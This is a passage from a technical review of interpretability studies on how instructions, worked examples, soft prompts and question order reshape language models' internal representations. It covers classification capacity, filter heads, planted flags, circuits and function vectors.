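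Capacity can fall even when the model keeps all the information. In the earlier example of four points with coordinates of ±1, let the first coordinate stand for sentiment and the second for topic. When the points are projected onto a random line, the two sentiment classes stay apart half the time, and so do the two topic classes. If a topic prompt triples the second coordinate, the topic classes stay apart on about 80% of lines and the sentiment classes on only about 20%. The sentiment coordinate is unchanged, though, and a linear probe could still read it perfectly.

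The participation ratio fell with more examples for both matching and non-matching tasks, so it doesn't explain why one capacity rose while the other fell. The alignment between each cloud's centre and its directions of variation did track this difference. The late-layer trade-off may therefore come more from how the clouds lie relative to the origin than from a loss of information. Probes on the same states would help distinguish these explanations.

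### Soft prompts worked without the middle-layer peak

At the content tokens, soft prompts had their effects in the later layers, where a prompt for one task lowered the capacity for the others. They did not produce the peak near layer 12, even though they had been trained by gradient descent on 500 sentences of the same kind.

At the final token, capacity for the trained task rose in the later layers as training went on. It ended higher than with the instruction but lower than with demonstrations, and it began rising at a later layer than with either. Capacity for the other tasks fell sharply, more than with demonstrations. In both cases, most of the difference between tasks came from how the clouds were arranged relative to each other rather than the shape of each one.

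Soft prompts had the highest accuracy of the three, so a model can do these tasks well without the early and middle-layer reorganisation that demonstrations cause. That makes it harder to argue that demonstrations work because of this reorganisation. It may still contribute when the prompt consists of examples, but the capacity curves alone are not enough to tell whether it does.

Some independent evidence suggests that soft prompts can leave a model's processing of the question largely unchanged. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) uses a soft prompt of 256 vectors to make a 20-billion-parameter model imitate a version further trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The soft prompt worked mainly because the response tokens attended to it directly, and less because it changed how the model processed the question. This setting differs from one-word classification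 because a long response has many later positions that can attend to the prompt. Other soft prompts may also work differently, since gradient descent can settle on any vectors that lower the training loss.

### Better features for the task, or for any similar text?

Since examples for the wrong task also raised capacity at the content tokens, some of the effect must be general. Kirsanov and colleagues suggest that exposure to varied sentences strengthens the features of that kind of text, whichever task the examples demonstrate. This would still reorganise the content features, but not specifically for the requested task.

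The additional gain from matching examples is the best candidate for a task-specific effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the capacity for sentiment is 0.20 for raw sentences, 0.26 after topic examples and 0.30 after sentiment examples. The increase of 0.06 would be the general effect, and the further 0.04 would depend on which task the examples show.

The further part may come from the grouping, which shows the model which differences between the sentences matter. The emotion words in the labels might also draw out emotional features simply by appearing in the prompt, but letter labels raised content-token capacity about as much as word labels did, which counts against this.

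Some of the advantage of matching examples could also come from better coverage of the emotions, at least in small sets. Kirsanov and colleagues balanced each set over the classes of the task it demonstrated, so five sentiment examples include all five emotions. Five topic examples include all five topics, but if emotion is independent of topic, they have only about a 4% chance of including every emotion. Coverage should matter much less with 40 examples, because the chance of missing an emotion is below 0.1%.

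The raw control puts only the word "Text" and a colon before the input sentence, so forty demonstrations differ from it in length, style, format and vocabulary as well as in the task they show. A stricter test would use the same example sentences for every task and change only their labels. It would also include unlabelled sentences and unrelated text of the same length as controls, to show how much of the gain comes from having any long passage before the input.

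The repeated format can have an effect of its own. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) treated the states of successive tokens as a path and measured how sharply it bends. They gave Gemma 2 27B up to eight solved examples of tasks such as naming a country's capital. The path through the fixed template between question and answer became straighter with each added example. The path through the question became less straight after the first example and then stopped changing, and the path through the answer showed no consistent trend.

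In Kirsanov and colleagues' prompts, the final token belongs to this kind of template, since "Category:" follows every example. This repetition may account for part of the demonstrations' effect at that token. But straightness and separability are different properties, and the content tokens' capacity kept rising with further examples, while the straightness of the questions in the straightness study did not. The format is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

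Evidence from a different measure is consistent with a general improvement. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that models encode the input text in a usable form without demonstrations, and that adding them strengthens this encoding, even though a longer context contains more text that the model could confuse with the input.

These results make a general effect likely and a task-specific one plausible. The general gain might be smaller on ordinary text, which is usually less uniform than this synthetic dataset. One language model wrote all the dataset's sentences to similar specifications, so a few examples could reveal a good deal about the style of the next sentence.

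### Relevant prompts made no consistent difference to probes

Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, expected a prompt about a task to improve the model's representations of the text for that task, and an irrelevant prompt to leave them unchanged or make them worse. They wrote five prompt templates for each of four tasks: detecting toxic comments, classifying sentiment, classifying topics, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They also tested five strings of random words and the text with no prompt, for a total of 26 conditions.

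The capacity study used three models from 2018 and 2019. BERT and RoBERTa learn by filling in missing words, and each of their tokens can attend to the text on both sides. GPT-2 predicts the next token, as Llama does. For the main comparison, the researchers averaged the token states in the last or second-to-last layer and trained linear probes on eight datasets.

More relevant prompts did not consistently make the probe more accurate. On film reviews, with BERT's last layer, the probe's accuracy was 86.90% for the bare text, 87.07% with random words and 87.28% with a sentiment prompt. The sentiment prompt's gain over the bare text amounts to only 95 of the 25,000 test reviews. In RoBERTa's last layer, the same kind of prompt reduced accuracy from 90.73% to 90.48%.

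On toxic comments, BERT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 60.65 to 61.55 with toxicity prompts. Sentiment prompts helped about as much, raising it to 61.57. GPT-2 scored 60.25 without a prompt and did worse with every kind of prompt, including toxicity prompts. On Swahili news, prompts made of random words gave the highest score, 68.64, compared with 67.59 without a prompt.

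The two studies overlap only in part, so this result contradicts the capacity study less than it appears to. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy used no solved examples. Their prompts correspond to the instructions tested by Kirsanov and colleagues, which also changed little at the content tokens. The findings on instructions therefore roughly agree, and neither study gives much reason to think that describing a task in words makes the hidden states at those tokens better suited to it.

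They also measured different sites. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy's main averages include template tokens as well as text tokens. In GPT-2, a template placed before the text has the same states for every input, so including those states dilutes the text's contribution to the average. For example, ten template tokens before a 68-token text make up about 13% of the average. This dilution could lower a probe's score even if the text's own states didn't change.

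In a further test on BERT, the researchers left out the template after the model had processed it, which comes closer to the content-token measurement. The relevant prompts still had no consistent advantage. On film reviews, the sentiment prompt gave 87.18%, compared with 87.01% for random words. The prompts did affect the text through attention, since the differences between prompts practically disappeared when the researchers computed separate vectors for the template and the text and then averaged the two.

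None of this tests repackaging at a final token like the one in the capacity study. The classification templates end with the text, without a cue such as "Category:", and the probes on GPT-2 used averages over many tokens. An instruction could barely change those averages yet still change what information a later token receives from the same tokens. The probes also covered only the last layers, whereas demonstrations affected Llama's content tokens mainly in the early and middle layers.

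The size and training of the models may matter too. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy chose models with a few hundred million parameters, assuming that an effect common to all transformers should also be visible in small ones. They acknowledge that these models may have had too little training to benefit from prompts. Llama 3.1 8B is far larger and was trained on much more text, so their result may not hold for it.

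Finally, demonstrations could raise capacity by stretching the states, which doesn't necessarily make a probe more accurate. Training probes on Llama's content-token states, with and without demonstrations, would show whether the examples improve probe accuracy or only change the geometry of the classes.

### Capacity during multi-step answers

Kirsanov and colleagues studied only one-word classifications and left longer answers to later work. Chun and colleagues then used capacity to study answers that take many steps. Besides the nested true-or-false expressions, they gave Ministral a task in ordinary prose. The model read a short description of an applicant, compared details such as age and savings with given thresholds, and combined the four results to decide whether the applicant was eligible.

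They measured capacity at fixed points in the written solution, including the token just before each result. The classes at each point were the possible values of one intermediate result, such as "Met" and "Not Met". Because this task has two classes and sentiment has five, their absolute capacities are not comparable, but the rise and fall of capacity during an answer is still informative.

In the prose task, capacity rose, fell and rose again as it had with the logical expressions, even when the model could phrase its reasoning freely. Qwen2.5 7B, also tested on the free version, showed the same pattern although it got only 65% of the final decisions right. Ministral answered 99% of the hardest logical expressions correctly when it wrote out the steps, and 59% when it had to answer at once.

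In a multi-step answer, each new token is the final token until the next one is generated. It then becomes part of the context, and the causal mask keeps its state fixed. When capacity for an earlier result rises again, the model must have retrieved that result from the context or recomputed it at the new final token, because it cannot reorganise the old one. This is closer to repackaging than to reorganisation.

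Chun and colleagues have some evidence that the model uses attention to collect information about earlier results. In the logical expressions, the strength of attention from the current step to an earlier result correlated with the capacity for that result at the current step (r = 0.72 for the results the step directly needed). However, they did not block this attention, so the correlation does not establish that attention caused the rise in capacity.

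The study extends the capacity method to multi-step answers but does not compare kinds of prompt on them. Its step-by-step prompts all combined written instructions with a solved example, so the separate effects of the instructions and the example on the later steps remain unknown.

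## When the question comes before the content and when it comes after

Moving the question from before the content to after it is a simple causal test of the two routes. The causal mask stops content tokens from attending to a question that comes after them, so a question placed last can act only through repackaging at the final token. A question placed first can also reorganise the content features. Swapping internal states between runs then shows which route a model relies on in each order.

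Sen Sharma and colleagues ran this test on lists. A typical prompt listed a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen, asked for the fruit, and ended with "Answer:". Their main model, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, picked the right object 99.32% of the time whether the question came before or after the list, so nothing in its answers suggests that the order changes how it finds the object.

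### With the question last, the query holds the criterion

Copying a single head's query from one prompt to another redirects that head's attention, but it often fails to change the model's answer because other heads still apply the old criterion. The researchers therefore searched for a set of heads to patch together by training an on/off switch for every head in the model. The training objective rewarded a higher score for the item they wanted the model to choose and penalised each extra head. This left 79 heads, which they call filter heads. These make up fewer than 2% of the model's heads and are mostly in the middle layers.

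Suppose the source prompt asks for the fruit in a list that contains a cherry, and the destination prompt asks for the vehicle among a binder, a peach, a watch, a scooter and a phone. Without a patch, the model answers "scooter". The patch copies the filter heads' queries from the end of the source prompt into the destination run. It succeeds if the model now ranks "peach" above every other item in the destination list. Copying the source's answer could not produce this result, because the cherry is not in that list.

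The patch succeeded in 86.3% of cases (a causality of 0.863). The researchers patched the last two tokens, "Answer" and the colon, because the model might start filtering before it reaches the colon. Patching the colon alone gave 0.819. They also averaged each query over several versions of the source prompt, with the answer at a different place in the list each time. A single query sometimes carried the answer's position as well as the criterion, and averaging raised causality by 7 to 10 points.

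When the researchers used source prompts whose lists contained no matching item, causality was still 0.80. The query must therefore hold the criterion itself, not a particular answer, such as "cherry", that matches the peach only because the two are similar. Adding the queries for two criteria, such as fruit and vehicle, made the model look for an item that met either one, with a causality of 0.65.

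The heads found with object categories also worked for selecting people by profession (0.836). They worked less well for nationality (0.504) and for the country of a landmark (0.576), and hardly at all for rhymes (0.041). For nationalities and landmarks, asking the model to recall the relevant facts before showing the list raised causality by about ten points. Because this request came first, it could change the items' states and give the transferred query more to match. If so, both routes contributed, because the request reorganised the items' features and the query determined which of them reached the final token.

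The model also depends on these heads. When Sen Sharma and colleagues let the last token use them to attend only to the marker at the start of the input, accuracy fell from 100% to 22.5% on examples the model had previously answered correctly. Doing the same to 79 random heads left accuracy at 99.6%. The result does not extend to every list task. Accuracy was still 89.8% without the heads found for counting matches and 98.6% without those found for checking whether a match exists, so the model must do much of both tasks in other ways.

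To test what the query is compared with, the researchers again patched in the query for "fruit", but also swapped the filter heads' keys for two items in the destination list, such as the peach and the watch. The model then chose the watch, and swaps like this worked in 78.3% of cases. The item's key therefore supplies the category that the query looks for. This is repackaging in a large model, with direct evidence for the role of both the query and the keys.

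### With the question first, the items carry flags

The same transfer almost never worked when both prompts put the question before the list. Sen Sharma and colleagues attribute the failure to flags, which are marks that the model stores in the items' states as it reads them. The final token then only needs to find the flagged item.

They first tried to remove the flags by replacing each item's states at every layer with those of the same word in a neutral text with no question. Accuracy fell to 46.09% with the question first, but stayed at 96.06% with the question last. Replacing the states therefore did little damage in itself, and most of the loss with the question first must come from removing something the question had added.

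An accuracy of 46% is still well above the 17% or so expected from guessing on a list of six. The filter heads may account for some of the remaining correct answers. The commas between items may also have kept traces of the results, since the procedure replaced only the states of the items' own tokens.

### Planting a flag on the wrong item

The planted-flag experiment tests whether a flag can determine the answer. Take a list of a peach, a scooter, a phone and a horse. Two prompts put a question before this same list: the source asks for the fruit and the destination for the vehicle. The experiment combines two interventions in the destination run:

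1. At one chosen layer, the researchers replace the states of the last two tokens with those from the source run. In an early layer this can transfer the criterion "fruit", and in a late layer it transfers the finished answer, "peach".
2. They replace each item's states at all layers with states from runs that asked other questions about the same list. The phone's states come from a run that asked for an electronic device, so the phone carries a flag. The other items' states come from runs in which they did not match the question, so they carry none.

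The phone is now the only flagged item, although neither the source nor the destination prompt asks for an electronic device. The model should choose the phone if it relies on the flags, and the peach or the scooter if it applies the criterion at the end.

With the last-token patch in the early-to-middle layers, the model consistently chose the flagged item. Without the second intervention, the destination's own answer, here the scooter, ranked first in the early layers instead. Planting the flag made these two items almost swap places. The researchers report broadly similar results for Gemma 2 27B.

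The same intervention had almost no effect when the question came last. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the causal mask nearly guarantees the result. If two prompts are identical through the end of the list, the items' states are the same whatever question follows, so the intervention replaces them with identical copies. The earlier test with neutral text is a better control because the states it inserted could differ from the originals.

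The experiment also replaces whole item states, not a single "match" feature. It shows that the question reorganised those states and that the model used the change to choose its answer, but it doesn't show that the change is one simple flag that is the same for every question.

### Both mechanisms are partly active

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested how far the filter heads still work when the question comes first by moving queries from question-first prompts into prompts that ended with a question. Causality was 0.398, so the final token's query still contained part of the criterion, even though the model relied mostly on flags in the question-first prompts.

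For Gemma 2 27B, they report all four combinations of order:

| Query taken from | Moved into a prompt with the question last | Moved into a prompt with the question first |
|---|---|---|
| Question last | 0.824 | 0.412 |
| Question first | 0.190 | 0.055 |

A query from a question-last prompt worked half as often when the destination put its question first. Flags on the destination's items would explain this, because they favour the destination's original answer. Queries from question-first prompts did much worse even without such flags, which suggests that they encoded the criterion only weakly. The original question-first transfer therefore seems to have failed both because the query was weaker and because the flags competed with it.

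### Options that cannot use the passage

Order didn't affect accuracy on the lists, but it had a large effect on reading tests. *Lost in the Prompt Order* tested 21 models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about a passage. One prompt put the passage before the question and its four options, and the other put it after them. Both prompts ended by asking for a letter from A to D.

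Average accuracy was 69.26% with the passage first and 54.54% with it last, a gap of 14.72 points. The researchers attribute the gap to the causal mask. Removing the passage barely changed accuracy when it came last.

The gap doesn't seem to come from models seeing more passage-first prompts during instruction tuning, because it was no larger in tuned models (14.12 points) than in their base versions (14.70). Giving five solved examples in the passage-last format added only 3.1 points. The models also hadn't forgotten the options by the end of the passage, since they could repeat them correctly 94.7% of the time, compared with 93.5% in the other order.

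As a causal test, the researchers recorded the options' states from the passage-first prompt and patched them into the middle-to-late layers of the passage-last prompt. This raised average accuracy by 6.0 points, closing about 40% of the gap. On RACE-M, a set of middle-school reading questions, accuracy rose from 49.57% to 62.22%, closing about half of that dataset's gap. On short science questions, it rose by less than one point. Repeating the options after the passage, without any patching, raised average accuracy by 8.2 points, slightly more than patching did.

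They also blocked the options from attending to the passage in the passage-first prompt. Accuracy fell by 26.8 points to 42.46%, about 12 points lower than with the passage last, where the options cannot attend to the passage either. The blocking must therefore have done extra damage, perhaps by producing states that the later layers were not trained to handle, so the fall probably overstates how much the models normally depend on this connection.

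These results complicate the idea that putting the question first helps the model process the content. With the passage last, the model could mark the relevant parts as it processes them, much as it flags items in a list, but any such marking did not make up for options that lacked the passage's information. Ten tuned models also did worse on open-ended questions, which have no options, when the question came before the passage. The difference was 15.14 points of F1 with four distracting passages added.

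Order may have mattered for only one task because the two require different comparisons. To judge whether a peach is a fruit, the model needs only the item and the question, so it can store the result on the item at once. To judge an answer option, it also needs the passage. If the options come first, the model must make that comparison later, using option states computed without the passage. Writing out its reasoning gives it more tokens for the comparison, and reduced the gap to 7.47 points.

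### Attention in both directions

If the causal mask causes the gap, the gap should disappear in models whose tokens attend in both directions. The gap was 0.02 points in BERT-style models and 2.30 points in Flan-T5, which encodes the whole prompt with bidirectional attention before generating an answer. Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model that generates text by gradually filling in masked tokens, also had a gap close to zero.

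The BERT-style result is the weakest evidence of these. *Lost in the Prompt Order* compares it to the result for small Mamba models, which read from left to right without standard attention and scored too close to chance to leave much room for a gap. Flan-T5 and Dream are more informative, as is FalconMamba 7B, a larger left-to-right model that could do the task and had a gap of 18.5 points. These results suggest that the gap depends mainly on whether a token can use later text, whatever mechanism carries the information.

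Access to the prompt doesn't determine how a model will use it, though. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, studied robot models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In two related models, π0 and π0.5, the image tokens can attend to the instruction. The researchers changed only the name of the requested object and measured how much the image tokens' keys changed.

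In π0.5, the keys typically changed 1.6 to 1.9 times as much at the two named objects as in parts of the image containing neither. In π0, they changed only 0.4 to 0.5 times as much. Blocking π0.5's image tokens from attending to the instruction cut the number of times the robot reached a moved object from 29 to 0 in 200 attempts, so the model does use the instruction's effect on the image tokens. Both models were built from the same vision-language model, which suggests that later training can determine whether an instruction changes the content at the relevant objects.

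### Flags on list items, but little change in capacity

The flags seem to conflict with Kirsanov and colleagues' finding that an instruction before a sentence left capacity at the content tokens close to that of the raw sentence. Both studies placed a task description before the content and examined the states at the content tokens. Cheng and Kriegeskorte's results cannot resolve the apparent conflict because they concern only the final token.

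The results conflict partly because capacity measures separability, while the planted-flag experiment tests whether a change in the states affects the model's answer. The key-swap result shows that items carry their categories even when the question comes last, so a flag need not make fruit much easier to separate from vehicles. Nobody has measured capacity on the flagged items, so it is unclear how much of the conflict this difference between the methods explains.

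The capacity study's averaging could also hide a flag stored on a single token. Some examples hint that models do store sentence-level results this way. In a few texts with the question at the end, the filter heads attended to the last token of each false sentence, and Sen Sharma and colleagues applied the same approach to negative sentences in reviews. But these examples are only illustrations, and they concern features that were there before the question.

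Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) test averaging more directly in *Character Information in Language Models*. In 16 models, they trained linear probes to predict properties of a word, such as its last letter, from the states at the word's own tokens, using either the last token's state or the average over all the word's tokens. In one prompt, the word followed the beginning of a question about its last letter. In another, it followed only "In the word", and the question came later. A third prompt was a neutral sentence that began with "The word".

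Putting the question before the word raised probe accuracy for the last letter by 2.1 percentage points over "In the word", measured at the word's last token. But "In the word" raised accuracy by 4.1 points over "The word", although neither phrase asks anything. With averaged states, the two differences were 3.9 and 5.1 points. The question thus changed the word's states no more than a trivial change of wording did. Averaging was not the reason for this weak result, since the effect was also weak at the last token alone.

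This is evidence against averaging as a general explanation, but it doesn't rule it out for sentences, because averaging the few tokens of a short word hides much less than averaging a 20-token sentence. The result for word length, which was not part of the main planned test, is also less clear. Asking first raised probe accuracy at the last token by 8.9 points compared with "In the word", and accuracy rose in all 16 models. Changing the wording alone raised it by 6.3 points.

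The sensitivity to wording that Acharya and colleagues found is a reason to be cautious about any small change at the content tokens, but it probably does not explain the planted flags. A general effect of a different opening might disturb all the items, but it would not make the model choose the one item whose states came from a run in which it was the correct answer.

The kind of task may also explain the missing flags in the emotion study. "Find the fruit" gives the model a single criterion that each item either meets or doesn't. An instruction to choose among five emotions gives no such criterion, so there is no comparable property to flag. The model could store the most likely emotion in the sentence's tokens, or it could select one only at "Category:". Letter questions are different again, and filter heads also failed on rhymes, so the weak result for letters may not apply to questions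 about meaning. There is good evidence that the task matters for filter heads, but it is still a conjecture that this explains the emotion result, because no one has run the planted-flag experiment on emotion classification.

The studies also differ in model size. The flag tests used models with 70 and 27 billion parameters, while the capacity study used models with 8 and 2 billion. Sen Sharma and colleagues found filter heads in 8- and 9-billion-parameter models, with causalities of 0.826 and 0.856 on object selection, but report no flag tests for them. In the letter study, the effect of asking first did not reliably grow with model size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the reading tests, models with 9 billion parameters or fewer gave better answers when the options' states contained information from the passage. Small models can therefore store useful context in content tokens, though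 here the context came from a passage, not an instruction. It is unknown whether they also flag list items.

Finally, the models in the list study were all instruction-tuned, while those in the capacity study were base models. Instruction tuning might teach a model to use a question as soon as it appears. The nearly equal order gaps in base and tuned models are slight evidence against this, since they suggest that both kinds depend on context-aware options to a similar degree.

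*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) offers further indirect evidence from six base models and their tuned versions. Tuning corrected several base models' answers about whether negated statements were true, although probes could already decode the truth from the base models' states. Laubrock then swapped states between the base and tuned versions of four models. By mid-depth, the improvement came from the states of the tokens after the statement, which read its content. In lower layers, the statement's own states also contributed, strongly in one model, so tuning can change the content tokens too. These results make tuning a less likely source of the flags but don't exclude it. A direct test would look for flags in the base version of a model whose tuned version has them.

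## How worked examples pass task information to the answer

In Kirsanov and colleagues' study, demonstrations raised capacity at both the content tokens and the final token. Cutting connections inside the model can show how information gets from the examples to the answer, which capacity curves can't show.

Such experiments have to separate two effects. Take a prompt that pairs France with Paris and Japan with Tokyo, then ends with Egypt. The first pair can change the states of the second, because "Tokyo" can attend to "Paris". The examples can also change the state of "Egypt", the text the model has to answer about. Only the change to "Egypt" could be reorganisation in the sense used so far. A change to "Tokyo" can help the answer even if the examples leave the state of "Egypt" unchanged.

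### Cutting connections between positions

*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) traced how information flows through Gemma 2 2B on five tasks: copying a word, capitalising it, putting a verb in the past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport. The prompts had three or ten examples, with a tab between each input and its output. The final token was the tab after the new input.

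They treated the prompt as a graph. Each input and each output is one node, however many tokens it has. An edge represents all the information a later node can get by attending directly to an earlier one, across all layers and heads. To cut the edge from "Paris" to "Tokyo", they ran a second prompt with the same layout but random words, and recorded the keys and values at the position of "Paris". They then made "Tokyo" attend to these instead of the real ones, while every other position still had access to the real "Paris".

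A circuit is a set of edges left intact while the rest are cut. The researchers looked for a small circuit that kept at least 90% of the full model's accuracy. This tests whether those edges are enough for the task, whereas cutting a single edge tests only whether the model needs it.

They started with a "parallel" circuit based on earlier proposals. In it, each output attends to its own input, and the final token attends to all the outputs and the new input. No example can affect another example or the new input. The accuracies with ten examples were:

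| Task | Full model | Parallel circuit | Chosen circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Athlete's sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Country's capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |
| Capitalisation | 99% | 55% | 97% |

The parallel circuit was nearly enough for copying and past tenses, but it lost about half the accuracy on capital cities and capitalisation. Adding links from earlier outputs to later ones restored accuracy on capitalisation. For capital cities, the chosen circuit added links between neighbouring inputs and between neighbouring outputs. All five circuits met the 90% criterion with ten examples. With three examples, the circuit for capital cities fell just short, with an accuracy of 79% compared with 90% for the full model.

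The same circuits also met the criterion with ten examples in the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions. In these larger models, the parallel circuit lost much less on capitals, but its accuracy on capitalisation was only 16% and 34%. The extra links therefore don't simply become unnecessary as models grow.

Bakalova and colleagues describe two steps. In the lower half of the network, earlier examples alter the representations of later ones. The final token then gathers information from the examples, mostly in the middle and upper layers.

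Replacing the keys and values with ones from prompts that differed in a single respect tested what the links carry. The links from the outputs to the final token worked just as well with keys and values from prompts that paired other countries with their correct capitals, so the particular words didn't matter. Mismatched pairs, such as France with London, made four of the five tasks fail, but the sports task kept over 90% of its accuracy. The sports result may help explain why random labels sometimes do little harm. The links between outputs mainly carried the type of output, and sometimes the task itself, while those between inputs carried the type of input.

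### Examples also alter the text to be judged

The links between inputs can produce both effects because they run from one example to the next and from the last example to the new input. Bakalova and colleagues separated the two effects on the capitals task by replacing the earlier countries with random words, but only when computing what the final token read at one kind of position.

Doing this for the new country cut accuracy from 79% to 58% with three examples, and from 80% to 73% with ten. Doing it for the examples' outputs cut accuracy to 70% and 65%, respectively. Substituting other countries instead of random words did almost no harm in either place. Both effects therefore contribute, and they depend on the earlier inputs being countries rather than on which countries they are. Each test used only 100 items, so the smallest drop could be due to chance, but the 21-point drop at the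 new country probably isn't.

Prompts with a single example separate the effects more cleanly, because there is no second example to alter. The extended circuit then adds only one link to the parallel circuit, from the example's input to the new input. Adding this link raised accuracy from 23% to 46% on capitals and from 58% to 76% on sports. Accuracy changed little on past tenses and capitalisation, and fell from 91% to 85% on copying. The full model reached 80% on capitals, so other connections, including those through the separators, also matter.

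This is causal evidence that an example can change the content tokens in a way that improves the answer. It doesn't show that the change makes classes easier to separate, which is what the capacity study measured. But the two findings are consistent, since content-token capacity also responded mainly to samples of the input text and much less to the labels.

### How to extract a function vector

The second step, gathering information at the final token, has its own measure. A function vector is a sum of attention-head outputs that makes a model perform a task when added to its states. Eric Todd and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. For a task such as naming capitals, it works as follows:

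1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples, and average each head's output at the final token. Call this average $\bar a_h$ for head $h$.
2. Shuffle the labels in the examples, so that the prompt $\tilde p$ no longer shows the task.
3. Run the shuffled prompts again, replacing one head's output with its average, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rises.
4. Select the heads with the largest effects, often 20 of them, and add up their averages.

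In symbols, the score of a head and the function vector are

$$s_h = P(y \mid \tilde p,\ a_h := \bar a_h) - P(y \mid \tilde p), \qquad v = \sum_{h \in \text{top heads}} \bar a_h$$

If replacing a head's output raises the probability of "Cairo" from 5% to 12%, for instance, its score is 0.07.

The usual test adds the vector to the final token's state in a prompt with no examples. The content tokens come earlier, so the vector can't change them, and any accuracy it restores doesn't require reorganising them. The examples may still reorganise them in the original prompt, where they can also act on the new input.

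### Contributions that add up

In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted a function vector from each prompt and asked how the examples combine to form it. They got a separate vector for each example by letting the final token attend only to that example and the new input. A weighted sum of these vectors, using the same weights for all prompts in a batch, closely matched the vector of the whole prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 in the main tests on Gemma 2 2B. Injecting the sum also recovered most of the full vector's effect on accuracy.

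The close match comes partly from the particular examples and partly from what all prompts for a task have in common. The weighted sums explained at least 87.5% of the variance on average, but vectors taken from the wrong prompts often still explained 70 to 80%.

To study how the worked examples and the new input interact, Wang and colleagues masked attention from one example to another and between the examples and the new input. The final token could still attend to everything. Comparing this masked run with a normal one isolates what the examples and the new input gain from attending to each other.

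However, the mask stops the examples from altering either the new input or one another, so its results combine two effects that the capitals experiment separated. The accuracy test only partly avoids this problem. It injects the vector into a fresh prompt with a different input, so it measures task information and not how well the model represented the original input. But the original input could still have influenced the vector by changing the final token's query.

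The researchers then asked whether the gain came from where the heads attended or from what they collected. They took the queries and keys from either the masked or the normal run, and the values from either run, which gives four combinations. Let $F(1,0)$ be the accuracy with normal queries and keys but masked values, and so on. The average gain from normal queries and keys is

$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,0)-F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F(1,1)-F(0,1)\big]$$

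Suppose accuracy is 40% with everything masked, 60% with only the queries and keys restored, 45% with only the values restored, and 70% with both restored. Averaged over the two possible orders of restoration, the queries and keys account for 22.5 points of the 30-point gain and the values for 7.5.

Across six models, queries and keys contributed at least five points in 146 of 180 settings with ambiguous examples, and values did so in 56. With ordinary examples, queries and keys contributed that much in 37 of 90 settings, values did so in 17, and neither did in 48.

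The small effect on ordinary tasks is hard to compare with the large losses on capitals and capitalisation in the circuit study, because the two studies measured different outcomes. Bakalova and colleagues scored answers to the original prompt, so their losses include changes to the new input. They also substituted states from random words, which may do more damage than removing the attention. Nobody has run both interventions with the same outcome measure, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the measure and how much from the intervention.

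### When an example fits two tasks

The influence of examples on one another matters most when some of them are ambiguous. The past tense of "put" is "put", so this pair fits both the past-tense task and copying. When seven of the ten examples were pairs like this, Gemma 2 2B answered 95% of past-tense prompts correctly, but the parallel circuit answered only 56%. Adding links between neighbouring examples raised this to 68%, and a larger circuit that included the separators reached 90%.

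Bakalova and colleagues found that the important influence ran from the ambiguous examples to the clear ones. In the larger circuit, when they replaced what the final token read at the ambiguous examples with states from a prompt containing only ambiguous examples, accuracy stayed at 90%. When they did the same for the clear examples, using a prompt containing only clear ones, accuracy fell to 46%, although the replacements were still valid examples of the past tense. A clear example therefore needs ambiguous examples in its context to have its full effect. Because the patch did not replace the new verb's state, this is direct evidence that examples alter one another.

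Wang and colleagues offer a likely mechanism. In a similar test with three clear examples out of ten, the clear ones received 61% of the function-vector heads' attention to examples without the mask, but only 32%, close to an equal share, with it. Attention can make a large difference here because some examples are much more informative than others. On ordinary tasks, the examples are about equally informative, which may be why replacing the queries or keys with those from other prompts of the same task had almost no effect in the circuit study.

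Wang and colleagues also tested which part of the prompt makes the final token's query direct more attention to the clear examples. They computed the query from a prompt with unrelated examples but the same new input, or with the same examples but an unrelated input, and inserted it into the original run. On most ambiguous tasks, changing the examples shifted attention back towards the ambiguous examples and reduced accuracy more than changing the input did. Capitalisation was the main exception. The extra attention to clear examples therefore comes partly from the examples' effect on the final token's query, not only from changes to their own keys.

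### Do instructions produce the same function vectors?

A prompt can set the same task, such as naming a country's capital, with either an instruction or a list of solved examples. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared the function vectors that the two kinds of prompt produce on about 50 simple datasets. Their main models were Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version.

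Researchers adapted the extraction method to instructions by replacing the shuffled examples with uninformative text. This text was a random token sequence, a passage from Wikipedia or an instruction for another task, matched to the original instruction for length and probability. In the best models, adding the resulting vectors to prompts without instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%.

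Of the top 20 heads for each kind of prompt, seven were the same in the 3B models and four in the 8B models. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average, so the overlap is larger than chance would produce, but most of the heads differ. The shared heads tended to be in later layers, where their outputs for the two kinds of prompt were also more alike.

The choice of baseline may explain some of the difference. A prompt with shuffled capitals still indicates that the answer should be a city, while a random passage does not. Heads that supply only the type of answer could therefore score well for instructions but poorly for examples. The three uninformative texts yielded similar heads, but none kept the type of answer as shuffled labels do.

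Davidson and colleagues also built vectors from mismatched parts, using the heads found with one kind of prompt and the average outputs from the other. These worked less well than matched vectors, but accuracy usually fell less with instruction heads and example outputs than with example heads and instruction outputs. When they used control heads, either unrelated to both kinds of prompt or with the lowest scores, accuracy fell to the baseline or below, so an arbitrary set of heads would not have worked. The instruction heads seem to play some part in learning from examples, while the heads most important for examples are less useful for instructions.

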